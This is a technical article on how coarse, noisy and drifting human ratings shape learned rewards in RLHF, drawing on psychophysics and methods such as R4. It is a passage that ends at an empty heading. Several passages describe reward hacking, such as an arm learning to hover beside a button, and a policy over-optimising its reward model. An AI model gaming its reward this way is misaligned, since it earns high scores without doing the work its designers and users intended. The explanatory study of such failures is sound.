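# Imprecise human feedback in reinforcement learning: coarse ratings, ties and the learned reward

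## How a teacher's scores become a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and it gradually changes its behaviour to collect a larger total. Normally a programmer writes the rule that computes the reward. For many tasks nobody knows how to write such a rule well, but almost anyone can watch the result and tell whether it is good. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge samples of the agent's behaviour, a second program learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward. Researchers developed the method largely on games and simulated robots, and it became widely known at the end of 2022 through the chatbot ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as now one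 of several stages in training language models.

However, people's scores are imprecise and inconsistent, and these flaws carry over into the reward. People use only a few points of a scale, give similar attempts the same rough score, and sometimes contradict a score they gave an hour earlier.

### A robot arm and a button

In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023), Liu, Wu and colleagues had people train a simulated robot arm to press a button. One attempt lasts 300 steps. At each step the agent observes the state (roughly, where the arm and the button are) and picks an action, which is a small movement. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. A trajectory is the record of all the states and actions in one attempt, and a segment is a short piece of a trajectory. A trajectory's return is the sum of its rewards.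 Some researchers give later rewards less weight by multiplying the reward at step h by γ^h for some γ below 1, but the examples below use the plain sum.

The obvious reward for this task is 1 when the arm presses the button and 0 otherwise. But an untrained arm moves more or less at random and almost never hits the button, so nearly every attempt earns 0 and the agent has nothing to learn from. A programmer could add a small reward for being near the button, but the arm might then learn to hover beside it without ever pressing it. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) call this failure by its standard name, reward hacking, which means that the agent finds a loophole that earns high reward without doing what the designer wanted.

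A person, the teacher, watches videos of attempts and scores each from 0 to 10. Liu and colleagues obtained a good policy from about 300 such scores. That is far too few to use directly as the reward, because a full training run on this task in their experiments had 3,000 attempts, or 900,000 steps, and the learning algorithm needs a reward for every step. A neural network called the reward model supplies these rewards. It takes in a state, or a state and an action, and outputs a reward, even for moments the teacher never saw. The teacher judged only whole attempts, so the network isn't told which of the 300 steps in an attempt contributed to its score. Training has to find rewards for single steps whose sums agree with the teacher's judgements of whole attempts.

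Training then runs in a loop:

1. The agent makes new attempts with its current policy.
2. The teacher scores some of them.
3. A fitting procedure adjusts the reward model to agree with all the scores so far.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so as to raise the return that the reward model predicts, and the loop starts again.

In the button-pressing runs, there were five requests for scores for every ten attempts at first, and later ten for every hundred. The requests need to continue because, as the arm improves, it reaches states that no earlier attempt contained, and the reward model's predictions there are unreliable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which brought the method to modern neural networks, found that collecting judgements during training improved performance and kept the agent from exploiting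 weaknesses in the learned reward.

### Ratings, preferences and graded comparisons

A score from 0 to 10 is a rating, a judgement of one item on a fixed scale. Each level of the scale, together with the attempts the teacher assigns to it, forms a rating class. The number of levels varies widely between scales. In the experiments in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), participants sorted short clips of simulated robots into classes and chose how many classes to use, with a minimum of two.

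A preference is a judgement of which of two items is better. Christiano and colleagues showed teachers pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and got an answer every three to five seconds on average. The teachers could also answer that the clips were equally good or that they could not compare them. A forced-choice interface does not allow those two answers, so the teacher must always pick a winner.

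In a graded comparison, the teacher also rates how much better the preferred text is, such as "slightly better" or "much better". Lambert gives two common layouts for comparing texts A and B. One has five levels, from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. The other has eight levels and no tie option, so a teacher who sees no difference must still favor one text. Developers have often discarded these grades and used only the winner to fit the reward model.

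A rating comes with no reference point, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, so the teacher has to remember a standard through hundreds of attempts. A comparison provides a reference point but yields little information per answer. Both also combine several qualities in one judgement. If one attempt is fast and another careful, a teacher who has to pick a winner must weigh speed against care without saying how. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, let people name the qualities themselves and compare attempts on each one separately. Across six manipulation tasks, four of them on real robots, this beat training from success signals alone or from single overall preferences by 38 percentage points. Some of what looks like inconsistency in a teacher may therefore come from being asked to judge several qualities at once.

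### From two scores to a preference

This example uses invented scores for five attempts at pressing a button. In A the arm swings away from the button. In B it hovers just above. In C it touches the button without pushing it, in D it pushes halfway and slips off, and in E it presses the button fully. The teacher scores them 1, 4, 4, 7 and 9.

Liu and colleagues turn such scores into preferences instead of training the network to reproduce them. If D has 7 and B has 4, the teacher prefers D to B. Every scored attempt can be paired with every other, so 300 scores yield 44,850 pairs, while 300 direct comparisons would yield 300. The gain is smaller than it looks because all those pairs rest on the same 300 scores, and one careless score appears in 299 of the pairs.

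To learn from a preference, the fitting procedure needs a formula that links it to returns. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write R(i) for the return that the reward model predicts for attempt i. Then

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(j) − R(i)))

Equal returns give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Because only the difference matters, adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged, as Lambert points out, so the learned reward has no natural zero.

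The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the predictions fit the teacher's answers. For one pair it is

loss = −[ μ ln P(i preferred to j) + (1 − μ) ln P(j preferred to i) ]

where μ is 1 if the teacher preferred i and 0 if the teacher preferred j. Suppose the reward model currently predicts a return of 2.5 for D and 1.5 for B. It then gives D a 73% chance of winning. The teacher did prefer D, and the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. Had the teacher preferred B, it would have been −ln 0.27, about 1.31. Fitting means changing the network's weights, a little at a time, so that the loss summed over all pairs goes down. Here that pushes the predicted returns of D and B further apart: a lead of 2 would bring the loss to 0.13.

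B and C tie with 4 points each. Christiano and colleagues set μ to one half when a teacher calls two clips equally good, which makes the loss smallest when the two predicted returns are equal. They leave out pairs that the teacher could not compare.

### Coarseness, noise and drift

Three different things can go wrong with the scores. To tell them apart, imagine that the teacher has an exact standard, the score that unlimited patience and a perfect eye would produce. (This is a convenience. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that where judgements are a matter of taste there may be no true reward behind them.)

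| Scores for the five attempts | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact standard | 1.2 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 9.3 |
| Coarseness: whole numbers | 1 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Coarseness: only 0, 5 and 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Noise: first viewing | 1.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 6.5 | 9.4 |
| Noise: second viewing | 1.5 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 7.1 | 9.1 |
| Drift: half a point stricter each time | 1.2 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 7.3 |

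Coarseness is the loss of detail that occurs when the scale has few levels or the teacher uses only a few of them. With whole numbers, B and C get the same score. With three levels, D gets the same score as B and C, and a half-pressed button scores no higher than a hovering arm. Coarseness alone never reverses an order. It also has the same effect every time, so asking the teacher again adds no information.

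Noise is random variation in the scores a teacher gives the same attempt. For example, B may beat C on the first viewing and lose to it on the second. Metz and colleagues treat this as a lack of precision and suggest measuring it by asking about the same behaviour several times. Averaging the scores from many viewings would recover the right order. Christiano and colleagues allow for noise in their formula by assuming that one answer in ten is random, so the predicted chance of a win never exceeds 95%, however large the lead.

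Drift is a gradual change in the teacher's standard. A teacher who has watched the arm improve may come to expect more of it. In the last row, each attempt loses half a point more than the one before, so C scores lower than B, even though it is better, because it came later. Averaging does not help if the order of viewing stays the same, but showing the teacher old attempts next to the new one can help. Liu and colleagues' scoring screen displayed four earlier attempts with their scores and let users revise those scores.

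In practice the three occur together, and rounding can hide noise or magnify it. If a teacher's impression of E slips from 9.4 to 9.1, the teacher writes down 9 both times and looks consistent. On the first viewing, the same teacher rounds B up to 5 and C down to 4, which turns noise of a few tenths into a full-point difference in the wrong direction.

### What a tie can mean

When two attempts both get a 4, the record does not show why. They may be equally good, as when two full presses take different routes and the teacher cares only that the button goes down. One may be better by too little to see, as when an arm stops a millimetre closer to the button on a small video. Or the teacher may see the difference but have no score to express it. C clearly touches the button and B does not, but a teacher who thinks both belong between 3 and 5 can only give each a 4.

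A scale with few levels makes ties of this last kind unavoidable. Whole numbers from 0 to 10 give eleven levels. If 300 attempts are spread over them as evenly as possible, 3,942 of the 44,850 pairs (almost 9%) tie, even when no two attempts are equally good. Real scores cluster at some levels, which produces more ties.

Adding levels to the scale would separate B from C, but it wouldn't reveal a difference of a millimetre, though a closer camera might. When the attempts really are equal, the tie is correct and worth keeping. But with μ at one half, the fitting procedure treats all these cases alike and pulls the two predicted returns together.

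### Why small errors matter

An error of a few tenths in a handful of scores can matter when the reward model is used to train an agent, though it would mostly be harmless if the model only had to rank recorded attempts. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the reward model is fitted to predict comparisons but then used to steer an agent, and that this mismatch can lead to worse policies. The agent searches for the behaviour with the highest predicted return, which can be high because the behaviour is good or because the reward model overrates it.

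Suppose a few noisy scores cause the reward model to give 0.02 too much reward for each step the arm spends hovering over the button. The error is too small to notice on one step, but over 300 steps it adds up to 6. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 6 means a 99.8% predicted probability that the teacher would prefer the hovering arm. A policy trained on this reward may learn to hover. If the teacher then sees the hovering and gives it a low score, the next round of fitting can correct the error, provided the teacher can tell that hovering is worse than what the arm should be doing and the rating scale is fine enough to record the difference.

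That condition gets harder to meet as training succeeds. Early attempts range from hopeless to passable, so even a crude scale separates them. Later attempts are nearly all good and alike, and Liu and colleagues observe that people resort to vague, approximate scores for such attempts.

A policy can over-optimise its reward model, raising its score without improving by a separate measure. In a 2022 experiment that Lambert describes, researchers at the AI company Anthropic showed this directly with a language model. They split a set of human preferences in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They then trained the language model on one reward model and used the other only as a check. Scores from both rose until about 150,000 training samples, after which gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second. Lambert considers some over-optimisation of this kind unavoidable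 wherever the reward is a learned model.

Many errors are still harmless. A teacher who scores every behaviour one point too low produces the same preferences as a fair one. Confusing A with an equally bad behaviour hardly matters once the arm has stopped doing either. The scores people gave the button-pressing arm were surely coarse and noisy, yet it learned to press the button. Errors do damage when they change which behaviour ranks highest, and how often a teacher makes such errors depends first of all on how small a difference in quality a person can reliably see.

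## How finely people can judge

Psychologists have long measured how finely people can judge simple stimuli such as tones, weights and lines. People are good at telling two tones apart when they hear one right after the other, but much worse at labelling a single tone. A teacher who scores attempts from 0 to 10 also has to label them one at a time.

### Labelling one item at a time

In an absolute identification experiment, the items differ in only one respect, such as pitch, and each has a number. If the items are tones, a participant hears one, names its number, and usually learns the right answer before hearing the next. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, Miller (1956) reviewed the early experiments of this kind. In one, Irwin Pollack used between 2 and 14 tones from 100 to 8,000 hertz. Listeners never confused two or three tones, rarely confused four, and often made mistakes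 with five or more.

Miller expressed the results in bits. One bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely possibilities, and two bits are needed to decide between four. A listener who recognised all 14 tones every time would transmit log₂ 14 ≈ 3.8 bits per answer. Pollack's listeners levelled off at about 2.5 bits however many tones he added, the equivalent of identifying six tones perfectly.

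The results for other senses were similar: 1.9 bits for the saltiness of water, 2.3 for loudness and 3.25 for the position of a pointer between two marks. Across all the one-dimensional stimuli in the review, the mean was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 categories, with a range of 1.6 to 3.9 bits. Miller mentions one exception that he could not explain, people with absolute pitch, who can identify 50 or 60 pitches.

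Giving each of 300 trajectories its own rank would take log₂ 300 = 8.2 bits per trajectory. A teacher whose scores each carry 2.6 bits can only narrow a trajectory down to a group of about 46. This limit can make the scores coarse, if the teacher uses only six classes and assigns them without error, or noisy, if the teacher uses all eleven scores and often misses by one or two.

Spreading the items further apart hardly helps. Pollack changed the range of frequencies by a factor of about 20, and the information transmitted changed by only a few percent. A person who can identify five high tones in one session and five low tones in another still makes mistakes when all ten come in one series. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) reports that people identify two neighbouring items almost perfectly when there are no others, but do considerably worse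 on the same two items within a larger set, so their hearing can't be what limits them there. The items at the two ends of a set are the easiest to identify, partly because a listener can miss in only one direction. That should help a teacher recognise a hopeless attempt, but it won't help much in ranking twenty attempts that all press the button.

### Telling two items apart

The just noticeable difference is the smallest difference that a person detects reliably, which often means in 75% of comparisons. *Wrapped Haptic Display for Communicating Physical Robot Learning* (2021) measures it for pressure. Ten participants compared a test pressure with a reference pressure and chose the one they judged higher. The researchers fitted a curve to the share of trials in which participants chose the test pressure. The just noticeable difference was the pressure at which the curve reached 75%, minus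 the reference pressure.

The fitted curve is logistic, like the Bradley-Terry formula. In that formula, a 75% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of ln 3, or about 1.1. So if the formula describes a teacher correctly, one just noticeable difference in quality is always a lead of about 1.1 in the learned return, whatever units the task uses.

The term suggests a threshold below which people see nothing. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, explained it differently: the difference is "just noticeable" because people give inconsistent answers about the same pair on different occasions. Each item produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value S. The standard deviation σ of these fluctuations, which Thurstone called the discriminal dispersion, is large for ambiguous items and small for clear ones. A person prefers item 1 to item 2 whenever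 the impression of item 1 happens to be higher. This gives

P(1 preferred to 2) = Φ( (S₁ − S₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂) )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and r is the correlation between the two fluctuations.

In the button-pressing example, attempts B and C have exact standards of 4.1 and 4.4. If the teacher's impressions fluctuate with a standard deviation of half a point and r = 0, the teacher prefers C, the better attempt, only 66% of the time. D, at 6.8, beats B more than 99.9% of the time. The teacher therefore confuses similar attempts often and dissimilar ones almost never, even with the same care and eyesight. Because 66% is better than chance, even answers about differences the teacher can't reliably notice contain some information.

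A positive correlation r is a reason to prefer comparisons to ratings. Thurstone observed that someone in a generous mood sees more merit in both of two handwriting samples. In a side-by-side comparison, much of that generosity cancels out. If r is 0.5, the teacher prefers C to B 73% of the time instead of 66%. Scores given on different days don't get this benefit, because the mood may have changed. Thurstone also described an opposite effect, in which one very fine sample makes its neighbour look worse, but expected it to be slight for complex material such as handwriting.

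### Judging against recent items

Even within one session, the score for an item depends on what came just before it. Stewart and colleagues describe a loudness experiment in which listeners underestimated tones that followed a softer tone and overestimated tones that followed a louder one. Psychologists call this pull towards the previous item assimilation, and it was stronger when the two tones differed more. Items two or more steps back have a weaker effect in the opposite direction, called contrast. Stewart and colleagues knew of no absolute identification experiment without strong sequence effects. They also found these effects in *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*, where people sorted simple stimuli into categories, which is closer to what a teacher with a rating scale does.

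A teacher might give attempt D an 8 just after giving attempt E a 9, but a 7 after a mediocre attempt. Such errors behave like noise if the attempts come in random order, but if they come in the order in which the agent made them, the errors depend on the stage of training and do not average out.

Stewart and colleagues propose that in absolute identification, people judge how each item differs from the previous one and combine that difference with the previous correct answer. A listener who knows that the last tone was number 4 and hears the current one as two steps higher answers 6. Their model reproduces the limit on information, the advantage of items at the ends and the sequence effects without the assumption, made by most theories, that people compare each item with magnitudes stored in long-term memory.

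Whether people lack a stored standard altogether is still disputed, though the sequence effects are not. Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007), in *Is absolute identification always relative?*, accept that the model predicts most of the choices people make but object that it does not predict how long they take. They also found that people were more accurate after a large jump between items, which the model could reproduce only by getting other effects wrong. In *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, Stewart replied that the model does predict this improvement when its parameters are estimated from single trials, though it underestimates how large the improvement is. Two later experiments in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* again produced evidence against the model.

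If judgement is wholly relative, a 7 means something like "a bit better than the last few". This matters for a learned reward because scores from early and late in training then aren't on the same scale. Participants in these experiments also had an advantage that teachers lack, because they were told the right answer after each trial.

Questionnaire researchers call drift in a person's standards over longer periods response shift. A patient who has got used to an illness may report less pain than before although the pain is the same. The laboratory experiments show a short-lived version of this. Stewart and colleagues cite a 1980 analysis of loudness judgements in which the boundaries between categories moved away from the previous tone, while the tones stayed equally easy to tell apart. This is evidence that standards move from one item to the next, but it doesn't show how far a teacher's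 standard drifts over an afternoon of watching robots.

### How many points a scale should have

If people can distinguish only about six levels, a scale with a hundred should add little. An experiment in Miller's review tested this by having observers judge the position of a pointer. In some trials they could answer with any number from 0 to 100, and in others they could choose only from the positions that could occur. Their answers conveyed about 3.25 bits of information in both cases.

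Questionnaire studies have had similar results, with some disagreement. For *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, Preston and Colman (2000) asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person rated the same five aspects, such as promptness and cleanliness, on eleven scales, ten with 2 to 11 levels and one with 101. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the ratings. The table gives the correlation between the two sets of ratings and the average marks out of 100 that respondents gave each scale.

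| Levels on the scale | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the repeat | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| "Ease of use" | 79 | 81 | 84 | 82 | 81 | 77 | 74 |
| "Allowed you to express your feelings adequately" | 18 | 40 | 64 | 69 | 73 | 73 | 79 |

In Preston and Colman's study, scales with two to four levels did worst on most measures. Ratings were most consistent with eight or nine levels and significantly less consistent with 101. Yet respondents felt that the 101-level scale expressed their opinions best, which suggests that people are poor judges of how precisely they rate. Preston and Colman recommend seven, nine or ten levels. Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories*, recommend four to seven and warn that offering more levels than people can tell apart may introduce new errors.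 Preston and Colman also review researchers who have argued for as few as two levels or for more than twenty.

These results apply only partly to trajectories. The respondents had visited different places, some very good and some very bad, and a correlation mostly measures whether a scale distinguishes those respondents. A teacher rating trajectories has to distinguish hundreds of items, many of them nearly alike. The correlations also don't detect a common shift in standards, since they would have been just as high if every respondent had become ten points stricter by the second occasion. The 0-to-10 scale that Liu and colleagues used for the robot arm looks reasonable on this evidence, and the studies give little reason to expect much benefit from a finer one.

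### From tones to trajectories

People can identify more items when the items differ in several ways. Two attempts to press a button can differ in speed, smoothness, accuracy and much else, whereas the tones in a simple identification experiment differ in only one way. In Miller's review, observers conveyed 4.6 bits of information about the position of a dot in a square, compared with 3.25 bits for a pointer on a line. Listeners reached 7.2 bits with tones that varied in six ways, enough to identify about 150 tones. That is close to the 8.2 bits needed to identify each of 300 trajectories.

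However, those listeners gave six separate ratings for each tone. A teacher who gives one overall score from 0 to 10 can convey at most log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits. Rating more dimensions conveys more information in total, although accuracy on each one falls as their number grows. Miller's figures therefore support asking about several qualities separately, as Torne and colleagues did, over asking for one finer score.

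People may judge more finely, even with a single score, when several dimensions vary together. In one experiment, observers transmitted about 2.7 bits when squares differed only in size, only in brightness or only in hue. When all three varied together, so that the largest square was always the brightest too, they transmitted 4.1 bits. A robot attempt that is faster, smoother and more accurate than another should be easier to rate than one that is only faster. Attempts are hard to rate when speed and care conflict, or when they differ in one small detail.

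Time also has a mixed effect. A longer look at a pointer raised the information from 3.2 to 3.9 bits, so a clip lasting several seconds may allow a finer judgement than a flash. But the teacher has to remember the beginning of the clip until it ends, and earlier clips for much longer. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) had people rank robot movements only three at a time because working memory is limited. Participants in a pilot study still needed a way to look back at movements they had already seen, which Liu and colleagues provided by displaying earlier attempts.

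### Tests with robot trajectories

A few studies have directly measured how well people tell trajectories apart. The most detailed is in *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025). Five people judged 105 pairs of videos of a simulated four-legged robot. A reference video showed the target posture, and participants chose the robot that was closer to it or answered "Can't decide". The robots differed in body height and tilt. The researchers scaled each robot's errors in height and tilt to the range of each feature and combined them into one distance from the target. The gap between two robots was the difference between their distances.

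At the smallest gaps, participants could not decide on about 60% of pairs. When they did decide, they were right more than 80% of the time at every gap size, and always right above a gap of 0.3. All five could decide on every pair only above 0.4, which is a large gap. By the researchers' formula, it is roughly the difference between a robot in the target posture and one that walks 16 centimetres too high and tilts by 4 degrees. Some undecided pairs may have looked quite different, since one robot can be too high by as much as another is too low, but they still count as close pairs because a teacher cares about quality.

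*S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern with other simulated robots. People chose the segment that better achieved a goal, such as running as fast as possible, and their choices matched the true returns less often when the two segments' returns were closer. Mu and colleagues also point out that some common methods for picking questions make such errors more likely. These methods fit several reward models and ask the teacher about the pairs on which the models disagree most, which tend to have similar returns.

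Accuracy varies widely between tasks and labellers. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) report that crowd workers agreed with the true ranking on 73% of pairs for a simulated running robot and 64% for a hopping one. Bakshi and Bose also labelled clips of a robot arm opening a drawer themselves, without knowing the true ranking. They answered "can't tell" on 13 to 18% of pairs and were right on almost 98% of the rest. An open drawer is easier to see than a slightly better hop, and the researchers knew the task well, so the gap can't be attributed to the crowd workers' carelessness alone.

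What people notice also depends on the robot and the tools they have. In *A Joint Motion Model for Human-Like Robot-Human Handover* (2018), two thirds of one group saw no difference between two ways of moving a humanoid robot, but the group readily saw a difference on an industrial arm. In *FARPLS* (2024), 42 people each compared 105 pairs of pick-and-place movements. Those who used an interface designed to bring out details took longer but were more consistent than those with an ordinary one, so part of the imprecision comes from details that people could see but overlook.

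People's choices can also differ from the true return because they are judging other things, rather than because they can't see the difference. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that people consider how promising the situation is at the start and end of a segment, as well as the reward collected in between. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) showed five volunteers the return of each segment, but for some pairs most of them still chose the segment with the lower return because the movement in the other looked clumsy.

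All of these tests used comparisons, and none measured how many levels of quality a person can identify in single trajectories, so their results can't be compared with Miller's figures in bits. Single scores are unlikely to be more precise than comparisons, because a teacher who can't decide between two robots on the same screen probably can't separate them reliably with scores given an hour apart.

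## The mathematics of a coarse rating scale

Ratings put two trajectories in order only if the trajectories fall into different classes. The information in one rating and the share of tied pairs describe how much detail this loses.

### Information in one rating

A rating with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits. The limit is 1 bit for "good" or "bad", 2.6 bits for six classes and 4.4 bits for the 21 half-point levels between 0 and 10. A rating reaches this limit only if the teacher uses all levels equally often and always gives the same trajectory the same rating. Suppose a teacher puts 60% of trajectories in one of six classes and 8% in each of the other five. Even if the teacher is consistent, a rating then carries only 1.9 bits on average, because the most common rating is easy to guess.

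Raters' inconsistency removes much more information than the coarseness of the scale does. *How Many Bits Per Rating* (Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) used data from people who had rated the same films twice. It computed the mutual information between the two ratings, which measures how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. If the person's opinion has stayed the same and is the only link between the two ratings, this figure is a lower bound on how much one rating reveals about the opinion. It was 0.42 bits out of a possible 1 on a 2-point scale, 0.83 out of 2.6 on a 6-point scale and 0.81 out of 3.3 on a 10-point scale, so going from six levels to ten gained nothing. People take longer to rate on longer scales, but ten levels still yielded more information per second than two, an estimated 0.19 bits against 0.11.

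### How many pairs tie

If a teacher spreads 300 trajectories evenly over six classes, each class holds 50 trajectories and 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 tied pairs. That makes 7,350 ties, or 16% of the 44,850 pairs. If the teacher instead spreads them over 21 half-point levels, each level holds 14 or 15 trajectories, and 1,995 pairs tie, about 4% of the total.

The share of pairs that tie is roughly 1/n when the n classes are equally full. In general it is about p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ², where pᵢ is the fraction of trajectories in class i, and any unevenness makes this sum larger. Training makes the classes very uneven. Suppose the exact scores of early attempts average 5 with a standard deviation of 2.5, and the teacher rounds them to whole numbers. About 11% of pairs tie. Once the agent has improved and its attempts average 8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, about half of all pairs tie, because nearly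 every attempt gets a 7, 8 or 9. With half-point levels, 27% would still tie.

White, Wu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* that ratings can become very unbalanced over a long training run. Ratings are unbalanced in the opposite direction at the start, when the agent still acts at random. In *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Rose, White and colleagues (2025) attribute the poorer results they sometimes saw with more rating classes to these uneven early ratings.

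One remedy is to place the rating levels where the trajectories fall. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, a simulated teacher began with narrow levels for bad attempts, merged them after the first 40 ratings, and added new levels at the top as the agent improved. A person could do the same if they can tell the good attempts apart.

### Fitting each return to a class

Instead of turning scores into preferences, a fitting procedure can learn from the classes directly. The method of White and colleagues first rescales the predicted returns so that the lowest among the rated trajectories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Call the rescaled return g. The procedure then places boundaries 0 = b₀ ≤ b₁ ≤ … ≤ bₙ = 1 so that each range contains as many trajectories as the teacher put in the corresponding class. The predicted probability that the teacher chooses class i is

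Q(i) = exp(−k(g − bᵢ)(g − bᵢ₊₁)) / Σⱼ exp(−k(g − bⱼ)(g − bⱼ₊₁))

The product (g − bᵢ)(g − bᵢ₊₁) is negative only when g lies between the two boundaries, so the class whose range contains g gets the highest probability. The constant k controls how sharply the probabilities change near a boundary. The loss for a trajectory is −ln Q(c), where c is the class the teacher chose. This is the cross-entropy loss again, with n possible answers instead of two. Fitting minimises the sum of this loss over all rated trajectories.

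On the scale that allows only 0, 5 and 10, three of the five button-pressing attempts (B, C and D) share the middle class. If the reward model already predicts the exact standards, the boundaries lie at 0.18 and 0.85, and the losses with k = 10 are as follows.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted return | 1.2 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 9.3 |
| Rescaled return g | 0 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 1 |
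| Teacher's class | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability of that class | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Loss | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The losses add up to 1.09. With the boundaries held fixed, moving B, C and D to the same return of 0.51 lowers the total to 0.80. Fitting therefore pushes a perfect reward model towards a worse one, in which hovering over the button earns as much as pressing it halfway. The procedure recomputes the boundaries as the predictions change, so the three returns need not become exactly equal. White and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not designed to distinguish trajectories within a class and may learn a less refined reward than a preference-based method would.

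They describe the probability of a class as highest when g is at the midpoint of its range, but this is roughly true only for the classes between the bottom and the top, and only if k is large. Multiplying out the product in the exponent gives the same g² term for every class, so it cancels from the fraction. The remaining terms make the bottom class most probable at g = 0 and the top class most probable at g = 1. With six classes of equal width and k = 1, the three lower classes each reach their highest probability at g = 0 and the three upper ones at g = 1. Rose and colleagues recommend a k near 1 after tests with simulated teachers, so good results evidently do not require the peaks to be at the midpoints. They also tried a formula based on the squared distance from g to the midpoint, but the same algebra shows that it is identical to the original for classes of equal width.

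*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) raises a different objection, that cross-entropy treats the classes as unrelated even though a 3 is closer to a 4 than to a 1. This is a fair criticism of an ordinary classifier, but it applies less to this one because its classes are ranges of a single quantity, the return. With five equal classes numbered 0 to 4 and k = 30, a trajectory the teacher put in class 3 has a loss of 1.5 if its return is in the middle of class 4 and 5.3 if it is in the middle of class 1.

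Wu and colleagues add a second loss that gives each rating a numerical target. To compute the target, they sum the rating over the steps of the segment, multiply by a constant, add 1 and take the logarithm. With their settings and a segment of 50 steps, the targets for ratings 0, 1, 2 and 3 would be about 0, 3.3, 3.9 and 4.3. The step from 0 to 1 is then nearly five times as large as the step from 1 to 2, and nothing in the teacher's ratings supports that difference. Ordinal regression doesn't need preset targets because it learns the boundaries between ratings from the data, together with the reward. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) applies ordinal regression to graded comparisons.

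### Ranking one trajectory from each class

Ranked Return Regression for RL, or R4, the method introduced in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, needs no boundaries. At each step the procedure draws one trajectory at random from every class, computes their predicted returns, and ranks them from 0 for the lowest to n − 1 for the highest. The loss compares these ranks with the teacher's ratings:

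loss = (1/n) Σ (rank − rating)²

Suppose the draw contains A, D and E, with ratings 0, 1 and 2, and the reward model predicts returns of 1.0, 4.5 and 3.2. The ranks are 0, 2 and 1, so the loss is (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67. The loss falls to 0 once E's predicted return exceeds D's by any margin. B, C and D share a class, so no draw contains two of them, and their predicted returns only have to lie between those of A and E.

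A small change in the network's weights usually leaves every ordinary rank unchanged, so these ranks provide no information about how to adjust the weights. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which are close to whole numbers but change smoothly with the returns. It also repeats the draw 64 times for each update, because a single draw can misrepresent the data.

### R4's guarantees

The mathematical results for R4 start from three assumptions. The first is that the teacher has a fixed true reward and assigns classes without error, so each class covers its own range of true returns. The second is that the network can represent that reward, and the third is that the ranking step produces exact ranks.

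Proposition 1 states that the true reward always minimises R4's loss but need not minimise the loss of White and colleagues. Ranking one trajectory from each class by the true reward gives ranks that match the ratings, so R4's loss is 0, the lowest value a sum of squares can take. The proof of the second half uses a counterexample in which the returns all lie slightly above the midpoints of their classes. The five attempts in the table are another counterexample if the boundaries stay fixed.

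By Theorem 1, a reward minimises R4's loss exactly when it gives every trajectory in a higher class a larger return than every trajectory in a lower class. Any such reward produces the right ranks in every draw and so has zero loss. Conversely, if the loss is zero in every draw, the ranks always match the ratings. Any two trajectories from different classes appear together in some draw, so the reward must order them correctly.

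Theorem 2 extends the result to soft ranks that differ from the true rank by at most ε, as long as ε is below (√(2n) − 2)/(n − 2), where n is the number of classes. The limit is 0.45 for three classes, 0.37 for six and 0.24 for 21, so finer scales need more accurate soft ranks.

The theorem guarantees that R4 admits every reward that agrees with the ratings and none that contradicts them. This guarantee is limited because many rewards agree with the ratings. One of them gives B a higher return than D, and so rewards the arm more for hovering than for pressing halfway. With 300 trajectories in six equal classes, the theorem guarantees no order for 7,350 pairs. It also does not cover trajectories that the teacher never rated.

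In practice the network may still get many of these right. It has to assign rewards to single steps, so if it has learned from A and E that pushing the button down earns reward, it will probably rank D above B. Unlike the older loss, R4 does not discourage such inferences.

### Ratings in the wrong class

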